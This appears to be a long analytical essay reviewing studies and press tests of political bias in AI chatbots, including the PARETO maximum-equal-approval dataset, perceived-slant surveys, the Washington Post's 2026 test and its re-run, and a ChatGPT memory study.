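Outside tests fill part of the gap. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against the companies' own published rules, using language models as judges. GPT-4.1's average score was 79%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The distinction is useful because a model that can argue for any view can also help someone manipulate voters. The Washington Post tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, and *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting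 your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that chatbots differed widely in how they handled political questions.

An October 2026 study resembles the invented example. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). If a grader treated every pick as a personal political opinion of equal severity, the two models would get the same bias score, even though they agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

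The researchers asked for a recommendation without saying which party they preferred, so the models chose the side. Users' right to ask for a perspective therefore does not explain these results. Differences between individual candidates are also unlikely to explain a 97% rate over so many races. Search may have contributed, since Grok's search results included the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% of answers. OpenAI's 2025 test would have missed any such effect.

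OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because the consumer apps declined to answer the same question. But Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later used simple prompts to get largely similar recommendations from the apps. The developer interface also matters because other companies build products on it, and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards.

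## Surveys of people on both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI use a model to decide whether an answer is biased. Other researchers survey the public and consider an answer neutral if people who disagree about the issue all accept it as fair.

### Why not aim for zero persuasion or plain objectivity?

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several models. Afterward, people of every political leaning were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, even though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

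One response would be to train models to have no effect on anyone's vote, by measuring how voting intentions shifted after many conversations and adjusting the model until the shift disappeared. Stray objects that people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If the facts favoured one candidate, the model could only keep the effect at zero by hiding them, arguing against them or lying. Robotics researchers have described the same problem, in which a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings would also resist changes made by people.

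This is a convincing argument against training a model to have zero effect. It does not rule out the more modest aim of not trying to persuade people who haven't asked for an argument. A shift towards one candidate is still worth investigating, since the model may have caused it by leaving out important information.

Stray also rejects plain objectivity as a goal, because a writer can mislead people using only true statements. An article about the minimum wage could report every lost job accurately and never mention poverty. A writer told to "just present the facts" still has to decide which facts matter most.

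Stray's alternative comes from Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as accurate accounts of their views, even though they still disagree. A developer could survey people on each side, ask whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, and choose the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

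### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the idea a formal definition. Take two groups on opposite sides of an issue, and let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be their approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other possible answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

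y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, and a survey gives these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters of the rise | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the rise | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| B: gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C: says the issue is complex and stops | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |

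Answer C has the smallest gap, but both groups prefer B to C, so C is not on the frontier. Of the other two answers, B has the smaller gap, so the rule selects it. Without the frontier requirement, the rule would select C, the evasive answer.

A researcher could measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores instead of the gap, or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and all three methods lead to that point. With only a few answers to choose from, the methods can give different results.

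The rule can also reject an answer that one side likes much more and the other likes almost as much. Suppose B scored 0.62 with both groups, and a fourth answer scored 0.80 with supporters and 0.61 with opponents. The rule would still choose B, even though its approval is 18 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. Stray and colleagues accept that other kinds of balance may sometimes be better. They favour equality partly because they think the purpose of neutrality, as in mediation, is to keep the trust of both sides.

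In Patten's terms, this is a kind of neutrality of effect, with approval as the effect. The scores therefore depend on the audience as well as the answer. If one side distrusted AI more than the other, a model might have to lean towards that side to reach equal approval.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the idea in May 2026 and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they assigned people to a side based on their answers to one standard polling question.

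The researchers then collected 10 prompts per issue, 200 in total, nearly all based on Reddit posts. For each issue, two prompts were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly to one side. One mildly leaning prompt was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

Each prompt received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. For the balanced answer, it condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first.

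The 7,434 participants, all in the US, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each. They didn't know which model had written it. They rated every answer on seven statements, which gave 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1, so a score of 0.68 means that the average rating was slightly below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

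| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
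| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

The balanced answer did best by a wide margin, and it also ranked first on 60% of issues under the other two measures of imbalance. Four of the five default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and the gap was largest for GPT's. Grok's default was nearly as popular with one side as with the other on average, but its lean varied widely by issue, towards the liberal side on abortion and basic income and towards the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. It reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because another answer usually did better with one side and at least as well with the other.

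The comparison puts the default answers at a slight disadvantage, because nobody had asked those models to be balanced or told them what the two sides were. The results are better evidence that an answer acceptable to both sides exists than evidence of which company makes the fairest model.

People most liked answers that took their own side. Approval of the balanced answer was about six points lower on each side, on average, but the gap was 26 points among conservatives on abortion and 14 points among liberals on police funding. Every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute these large gaps to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." This explanation is plausible, but paragraphs of equal length can differ in quality, and shortening the one-sided answers may have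 removed the arguments people liked most.

When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the average loss was 2 points or less. This means they considered an answer arguing only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both. Many of them may have partly taken "fair" to mean "agrees with me", which is a good reason to survey people on both sides.

Participants approved less of answers to charged prompts than of answers to neutral ones, and the gap was larger for default answers. OpenAI also found more bias in answers to charged prompts, so models may handle them worse. However, the participants were judging answers to someone else's question, and an offensive question may have annoyed them before they read the answer.

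Maximum equal approval suits questions that call for an overview, but not every political request. The one-sided answers scored below 0.50 with the opposing side, and a requested op-ed would probably score just as low. That low score would not justify refusing to write the op-ed.

### Which side an answer seems to favour

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans whether answers from language models seemed to favour one party. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 people pairs of anonymous answers and collected 180,126 evaluations. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Washington Post later used some of the questions in its own test.

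*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. One answer that people rated as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, called for the US to abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

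Elon Musk's xAI was the second most left-leaning company. When the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, Grok was the most left-leaning, according to *AI's Political Architecture* in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. But Grok 4.1 was nearly even in PARETO, and Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans when Convovo asked it to pick midterm candidates. These are different versions doing different tasks, so a finding about one version of Grok is weak evidence about the next.

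Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers expressed more uncertainty and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. People rated them as less slanted and higher in quality, and Polarization Research Lab notes that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The instruction is an easy improvement, but an auditor should check that it changes the arguments as well as the tone, because an answer can describe an issue as complex and still present the evidence for only one side.

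Hall argues in Free Systems that Americans don't want AI that echoes their views, citing the higher quality ratings that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave to answers people had judged unslanted. PARETO suggests the opposite, since participants gave their highest approval to answers on their own side. People may tend to describe an answer they like as unslanted, which could explain the difference. That tendency could not affect PARETO in the same way, because the researchers decided in advance which answers would take which side.

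Hall also reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. This is a problem for company tests meant to win public trust, but less so for tests that check whether two essays are equally thorough, since the public's first impression may be less reliable than a careful grader's judgement.

### How many viewpoints an answer covers

An answer can seem neutral and still leave out most of what people think. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore measure how much of the "Overton window", the range of reasonable answers to a question, an answer represents:

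coverage = viewpoints represented / viewpoints in the window

To measure Overton pluralism in language models, researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions in their own words and voted on statements written by other participants. The researchers treated people who voted alike as sharing a viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's Overton pluralism score is its average coverage of viewpoints across all the questions.

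The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. About 61% of participants held one of these two viewpoints and 5% held the other, so its score weighted by popularity is 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

Across all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score would be only 0.69.

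However, a perfect score may not be a sensible goal, because no short answer could represent all 19 viewpoints the researchers found on firing government workers. Each question had only about 60 participants, so very few people held some of these viewpoints. On gun control, 5% of participants is about three people. The weighted score is less sensitive to these small groups.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the perceived slant reported in the earlier study, using the seven models and 15 questions common to both. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. For example, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study. When the researchers later used a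 model to predict people's ratings, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest coverage of the 11 models scored at that point, although people had rated earlier Gemini models as the most neutral.

The three measures can disagree. The table shows plausible results for four invented answers about gun control.

| Answer | Perceived slant | Approval | Viewpoints covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss it | Little or none | Low on both sides | 0 of 6 |
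| Recommends one moderate compromise | Small | Middling on both sides | 1 of 6 |
| Gives the main case for each side | Small | High on both sides | 2 of 6 |
| Describes all six viewpoints | Hard to predict | Possibly lower, because it is long | 6 of 6 |

Stray and colleagues also argue that lengthening an answer by adding a viewpoint can only raise its coverage score, but can lower approval if the answer becomes tedious or includes something that another group dislikes. A developer optimising for slant alone might end up with the refusal, while one optimising for coverage alone might end up with a long list of opinions.

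### When a fair answer seems biased

All three measures rely on people's impressions, and people with strong opinions on opposite sides often see the same text as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In the best-known demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut. The students rated the coverage of Israel from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), where 5 was fair. The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students and 6.7 among pro-Arab students.

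The researchers identified two causes. Some people may agree about what the programme contains but think the truth favours their side, so even-handed coverage seems too generous to the other side. The two sides also perceive or remember the content differently. The pro-Israeli students recalled 57% of references to Israel as unfavourable, compared with 26% for the pro-Arab students. Students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias.

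Perloff, reviewing three decades of later research, reports that scores of studies have found the effect in various domains. But in pilot studies after the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency for supporters of Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan to see articles as hostile, perhaps because few participants still felt strongly about the election.

PARETO found hints of the effect. Participants strongly disliked the balanced answer in only 4% of cases, but 45% of the comments in those cases were complaints that it was one-sided. Stray suggests that even the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side on a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

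Low scores aren't a serious problem in themselves if distrust of AI lowers them equally on both sides, because maximum equal approval compares answers with each other. They are a problem if distrust lowers one side's scores more. Suppose both groups would give a balanced answer 0.68, but one group's leaders persuade it that AI is hostile, and its score falls to 0.58. The developer could make the scores equal again by moving the answer towards that group, but this would reward whichever side complained more. It would also violate the equal-justification standard, because the reason for the change would concern the side rather than the answer.

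Stray and colleagues acknowledge that one side might distrust AI more, but they found an average difference of only about one point for the balanced answer. This is reassuring about the people they surveyed, but it does not show what would happen if both parties knew their approval scores would determine how a widely used chatbot answered.

### When people approve of something false

Readers can approve of an answer because it repeats a falsehood they believe. PARETO mostly avoids this problem by asking about values. For example, it asks whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

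Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. They also expect the method to encourage accuracy, though they describe this as a hypothesis for future research. If an answer misleads people in favour of one side, the other side should notice and disapprove, so the answer with the highest equal approval should contain fewer misleading arguments.

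The hypothesis is reasonable for falsehoods that one side recognises and the other doesn't much care about. But it fails if both sides believe the same falsehood. It also fails if one side is strongly attached to a false claim, because correcting it would lower that side's approval, much as Rand warned about Community Notes. For a well-tested vaccine, equal approval among supporters and opponents might require the model to present the evidence as evenly divided, which would be false balance.

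Hall also accepts that neutrality and truth can conflict. Free Systems cites Google's Gemini, which in 2024 would not say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall wants developers to test factual accuracy separately and to explain when a model states a conclusion and when it stays neutral. This seems better than relying on an approval survey to measure both neutrality and accuracy.

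### Who counts as a side

The result also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. PARETO groups them using a separate question for each issue, which is better than dividing everyone into liberals and conservatives, since most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the usual left-right division.

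But PARETO allows only two sides. On abortion, people who want a total ban are in the same group as people who would allow exceptions. On the minimum wage, someone who wants to replace it with a basic income still has to answer the question about $15 an hour. An answer could get high average approval from a group while leaving out the views of a large minority within it.

Stray and colleagues suggest a method for choosing sides from survey data. If there is room for k sides in a population of n people, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views is entitled to representation. In a population of 1,000, the minimum group size is 250 with four sides and 500 with two. The method stops researchers from excluding a large group because they dislike its opinions, but someone still has to choose k, and that choice can determine whether a minority is represented.

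Stray also uses the number of believers to decide when a fringe view deserves attention. A model need not mention the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the shape of the Earth. It should present the best arguments for the theory if the user believes it or if an important policy depends on it, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will be more convincing. Stray warns that someone could exploit this approach by filling a model's training data with material that makes a fringe view look popular.

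Critics of formal equality argue that treating powerful and weak groups alike preserves the powerful group's power. Stray and colleagues respond that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that people often disagree about which side is more powerful, and that favouring either side would drive the other away. Giving small groups equal weight is an advantage over majority voting, but it helps only groups that researchers have recognised as sides.

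The researchers respond similarly to the worry that a model would spread dangerous ideas by presenting them fairly. They think excluding an idea that many people already hold is likely to do more harm, because a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence. A developer would have to define that exception without relying on approval, and apply it to both sides.

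## The Washington Post test of 2026 and its re-run

In June 2026 The Washington Post published "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them", which reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. A critic re-ran the test on two of the models, changing the conditions step by step, and the figure for GPT-5.5 fell to 15.8%. Both figures seem to be correct. They differ because the critic let the model write more freely and left out some of the questions.

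### Thirty questions in thirty words

The Post asked six models 30 political questions, some of them from the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. In a system prompt, it told each model to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grader (aged about 14). It also told the model not to mention details of the prompt, use the first person or give "the essay" a title. None of these instructions concerned politics. The Post then labelled each answer by whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

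Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the breakdown for four of the models. The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

| Model | Left only | Both | Right only | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
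| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

The other two were DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at 70% left-only, and Arya, at 50%. Arya belongs to the right-wing platform Gab, which says it built the model on "Christian values and conservative principles". According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times more often than right-leaning ones. Arya gave 15 left-only answers out of 30, so the difference seems more likely to have been twelve answers than a factor of twelve.

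Grok and Gemini have the same score in the last column, but for different reasons. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave only one, and its left-wing and right-wing answers almost cancelled out. On trans rights, Grok argued only the right-leaning side, which The Decoder notes is also Elon Musk's public position.

Small differences in the table mean very little. Each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and only one answer separates Claude from Grok in the left-only column. The 30 questions are not a random sample of political questions, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5 and from 27% to 61% for Claude. The Post also labelled only one answer per question from each model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how ten models respond to political cues, found that free-form answers vary more from run to run than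 multiple-choice ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that single-pass tests of this kind may be much less reliable than they appear. Still, chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

### What the re-run changed

The critic had three complaints. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for a political answer in 30 words. Some questions paired a left-leaning answer with a "right-leaning" one that most Republicans would reject. And on some topics, such as tariffs, the evidence favours the answer the Post counted as left-leaning.

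With the Post's instructions, the critic got similar results for GPT-5.5 and a slightly lower left-only share for Claude, 38% instead of 43%. The critic then removed the word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally the questions without a real partisan division, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

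| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, divisive questions only | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last condition, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81.1% of the time and Claude did so every time.

The fall in the last row comes entirely from the choice of questions, since the critic took those answers from the row above. The published percentages fit 150 answers per model in the first three conditions, five to each question, and 95 in the last. That means 19 questions stayed in and 11 dropped out. GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without a system prompt, and 36 of them were answers to the 11 questions that the critic dropped. Its left-only rate was therefore about 65% on the dropped questions and 16% on the rest. If a share w of the questions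 is of the first kind, the overall result is

left-only share = 0.65w + 0.16(1 − w)

With 11 such questions out of 30, the overall figure is 34%. An auditor could get any figure between 16% and 65% from the same model by changing only the mix of questions.

The effect of each earlier change is harder to isolate because the critic made the changes in a fixed order and their effects may interact. The critic also reported no results for the Post's 30-word format with only the 19 divisive questions, which would show whether short answers on mainstream disputes are one-sided too.

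When the critic tested the system prompt's sentences separately, the ban on titles surprisingly seemed to matter more than the ninth-grade reading level. The likely reason is the word "essay", since essays often argue for one side, and paraphrases without the word seemed to reduce the effect. These differences were within the margin of error, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Even if it is right, it does not explain why one-sided answers nearly always favored the left.

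### Why longer answers look more balanced

A long answer has more chances to include at least one argument from each side. Suppose each argument a model gives has a probability r of being right-leaning, and an answer contains k arguments. If the arguments are independent, the chance that none of them is right-leaning is

(1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 20%, an answer is left-only 80% of the time if it has one argument, 33% if it has five, and 11% if it has ten. In all three cases, four-fifths of the model's arguments favour the left. Real arguments are not independent draws, so this does not prove that GPT-5.5's longer answers were as slanted as its short ones, but it does make a fall in the left-only share weak evidence that the slant fell. An auditor who compares answers of different lengths should also count the arguments on each side.

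A 30-word limit also doesn't force a model to take sides. This answer, for example, covers both sides in 29 words: "A higher minimum wage raises pay for many low earners, but it can cost some workers their jobs. How to weigh those effects depends on values and local conditions." Gemini did something similar in 28 of its 30 answers. If the limit removed arguments at random, it should have removed left-leaning ones about as often as right-leaning ones, but GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer.

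The critic thinks that training gives models a mild centre-left inclination, that they usually correct for it, and that tight instructions interfere with the correction. This explanation fits the results, but it also makes the Post's test more useful than the critic suggests, because the test shows what a model does when it has little room to correct itself.

Such conditions do occur, for example when a business sets a word limit in its system prompt, or in a voice assistant, which can't read out six paragraphs. Grok 4.3 was also the model that replied when X users tagged Grok in a post, according to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), and people reading a public thread are unlikely to want an essay. The Post's 80% is therefore a fair description of GPT-5.5 under a strict length limit, but many readers will have taken it to describe an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, which it does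 poorly. Some ChatGPT users weren't talking to GPT-5.5 at all. *Templated or fully synthetic?* notes that free users could fall back to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, when traffic was high or they had reached their usage limit.

### The question about conquest

The Post asked the models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the US economy. The critic objects that "yes" is not the usual conservative answer, so a model that argues only against conquest has not shown a left-wing bias. The critic makes the same objection to questions about whether Russia is an ally, whether to ban labour unions, and whether America needs authoritarianism.

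The objection to the label is good, because most people on the right also oppose wars of conquest. An answer that agrees with most of both parties should not count as partisan. But the objection does not settle whether Gemini's answer was better than the others.

At 30 words, Gemini's answer seems closer to false balance than to neutrality. Giving each side a clause left no room to mention that conquest is illegal under international law or that few people support it, so the reader could easily conclude that this is an ordinary policy dispute, like the one over the minimum wage. In Gemini's defence, the user asked an either-or question, some people do make the economic argument, and reporting it is not the same as endorsing it. A longer answer that gave the argument along with its legal and moral problems would have been much less objectionable. Hall told Harrison that some "matters of principle"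 may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and the ban on conquest is a reasonable candidate.

The equal-justification standard allows the other five models to leave out the case for conquest if the reason does not depend on who supports it, such as that wars of aggression are illegal. An auditor could apply the swap test by asking whether the United States should conquer a country to save its rainforest or to hand its oil fields to the workers. If a model gave any argument for either of these wars, leaving out the case for the original one would need a justification.

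Dropping the question, as the critic did, avoids the problem but has drawbacks. The 30% threshold treats both parties alike, but the critic chose it after the Post had published its results, and 20% or 40% might have given a different answer. A view held by a quarter of Republicans is still held by millions of people, and the trimmed test could miss unfair treatment of them. A better solution might be to keep unpopular right-wing proposals and match each with an equally unpopular left-wing one, such as abolishing private property. If a model's answers opposed both, the left-only and right-only labels would cancel out.

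Labels also go out of date. The critic points out that before Donald Trump, most Republicans were happy to cite the evidence against tariffs. An answer that criticises tariffs might not have counted as left-leaning then, and it could stop counting as left-leaning if the party's position changes.

Some of the questions were also loaded. One asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail. Many conservatives would say they support academic freedom and also want voters to have some influence over public universities. A model that defends academic freedom is therefore scored as leaning left for accepting the question's terms. *Framing the Narrative* suggests that the Post's format makes this worse, because changing a question's premise affected open answers more than multiple-choice ones in eight of ten models.

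### Mentioning both sides and choosing one

Readers of the re-run objected that a model could get a perfect score under the Post's method by always mentioning both sides, even if it chose the left-wing policy every time.

The critic had partly anticipated this and scored the answers again by stricter criteria, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as graders. The first criterion was whether an answer preferred the left's arguments or failed to take the right's seriously. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers, and none of Claude's, failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance.

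These percentages also fit the final set of 95 answers, which produced the 15.8% and 0% figures. So the readers' objection accurately describes GPT-5.5, which presented both sides but still favoured the left in more than half of its answers.

The second criterion was the overall leaning of an answer, including the quality of the evidence, the framing and the final recommendation. The critic added it partly to allow for loaded questions. It made only a small difference for GPT-5.5. The graders judged 67.4% of its answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. They judged 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

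Some of these preferences may be justified, as when an answer on tariffs favours the side with better evidence, but the stricter scores don't distinguish them from preferences that only reflect one set of values.

The critic also checked the choice to use models as graders. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so the new grader is unlikely to explain the lower left-only figures. But those 180 answers were very short, and the graders had more trouble with longer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with about 94% of Fable 5's initial labels, while Fable 5 agreed with only about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit, where Fable 5 sometimes labeled an answer "both" even though it mentioned right-leaning ideas only to give them little credence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in about 90% of the disputed cases, and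 the critic did so in 19 of the 20 they read. That settles how to apply the critic's definition of "both", but a developer who wanted a good score could still earn the label by adding a token sentence.

This has a precedent in broadcasting. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed US stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems reports the criticism that networks avoided contentious issues for fear of having to give airtime to everyone.

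### Which results survive a change of design

Other researchers have also found that small choices in testing can change a model's apparent politics. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tried 30 variations of the prompt on 11 models. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some of them, but models trained to follow instructions still leaned considerably to the left. In the re-run, the lean was likewise smaller than the headline figure but didn't disappear.

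*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports a far larger effect. The framing in the system prompt explained 88% to 96% of the variation in models' positions on four political scales, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The paper acknowledges that the first figure is high partly by construction, because the researchers wrote the framings to cover the whole ideological range. The Post's system prompt is more worrying for an auditor because it had no political content and the result still moved a long way.

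Changing the task can even reverse the ranking. The company Vetto tested neutrality in adversarial conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with one model playing the user and a panel of four models as judges. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%. GPT-5.5 passed 34% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last of the five models at 30%. This may be because listing two sides in a single short answer takes a different ability from staying neutral when a user keeps pushing.

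GPT-5.5 was more one-sided than Claude Opus 4.8 in the Post's test, in all four conditions of the re-run and under both of the stricter criteria. It also did worse in Vetto's conversations. The size of the gap depended heavily on the design, but its direction never changed. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* therefore goes a little too far for these two models when it concludes that there is no reliable way to elicit a chatbot's political "opinions" because they are so sensitive to the prompt.

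## Whether answers change with the user, the language or the country

Most of the tests described so far sent a fixed set of English prompts to a model that had no information about the user. Real users have chat histories, and many of them write in other languages or vote in countries with more than two main parties. A model could do well on every American matched pair and still give users different political information depending on their chat history, language or country.

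### The same questions in 160 accounts

ChatGPT's memory feature summarises a user's past conversations and uses them in later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember them. Someone who once mentioned working in a hospital may therefore get a different answer about a Senate race. Princeton researchers tested this in the last days before the 2026 midterms, and the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports their first results.

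Between 31 October and 3 November, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

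The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers together, in random order, without being told which ones used memory.

ChatGPT almost never gives the same answer twice, so an answer with memory and an answer without it would usually differ a little even if memory had no effect. The difference between the two answers without memory shows how much variation to expect from chance. If P is an answer with memory and T an answer without it, the effect of memory is roughly

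average |P − T| − |T₁ − T₂|

Suppose the two answers without memory score 0 and −1, and both answers with memory score −2. The gaps between the two settings average 1.5, but the answers without memory differ from each other by 1, so memory accounts for only 0.5. An auditor who sent the question only once in each setting might have reported an effect of 2.

Over all the questions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was largest for questions about the news. This shows only that the slant changed, although the researchers describe it as more partisan slant in personalised answers. In one of their examples, the answer for a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory made it more neutral. Memory could also increase the gap simply by making answers more erratic.

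The other main result is that, with memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Erratic answers can't explain a shift in a particular direction. The average shift is less than a tenth of a point, which could mean that nearly every answer moved imperceptibly or that one answer in twelve moved by a whole point. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

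The judges found only 2 such recommendations in 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but if half the answers used memory, that would happen by chance one time in four. The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. However, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes them as saying that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, for example in their citations of government websites.

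The researchers call these results preliminary and expect the numbers to change. Turning memory off also doesn't make a user anonymous, because the model often still has access to the person's name and approximate location. If ChatGPT adjusts its answers to those details, it does so in both settings, so the comparison wouldn't detect it.

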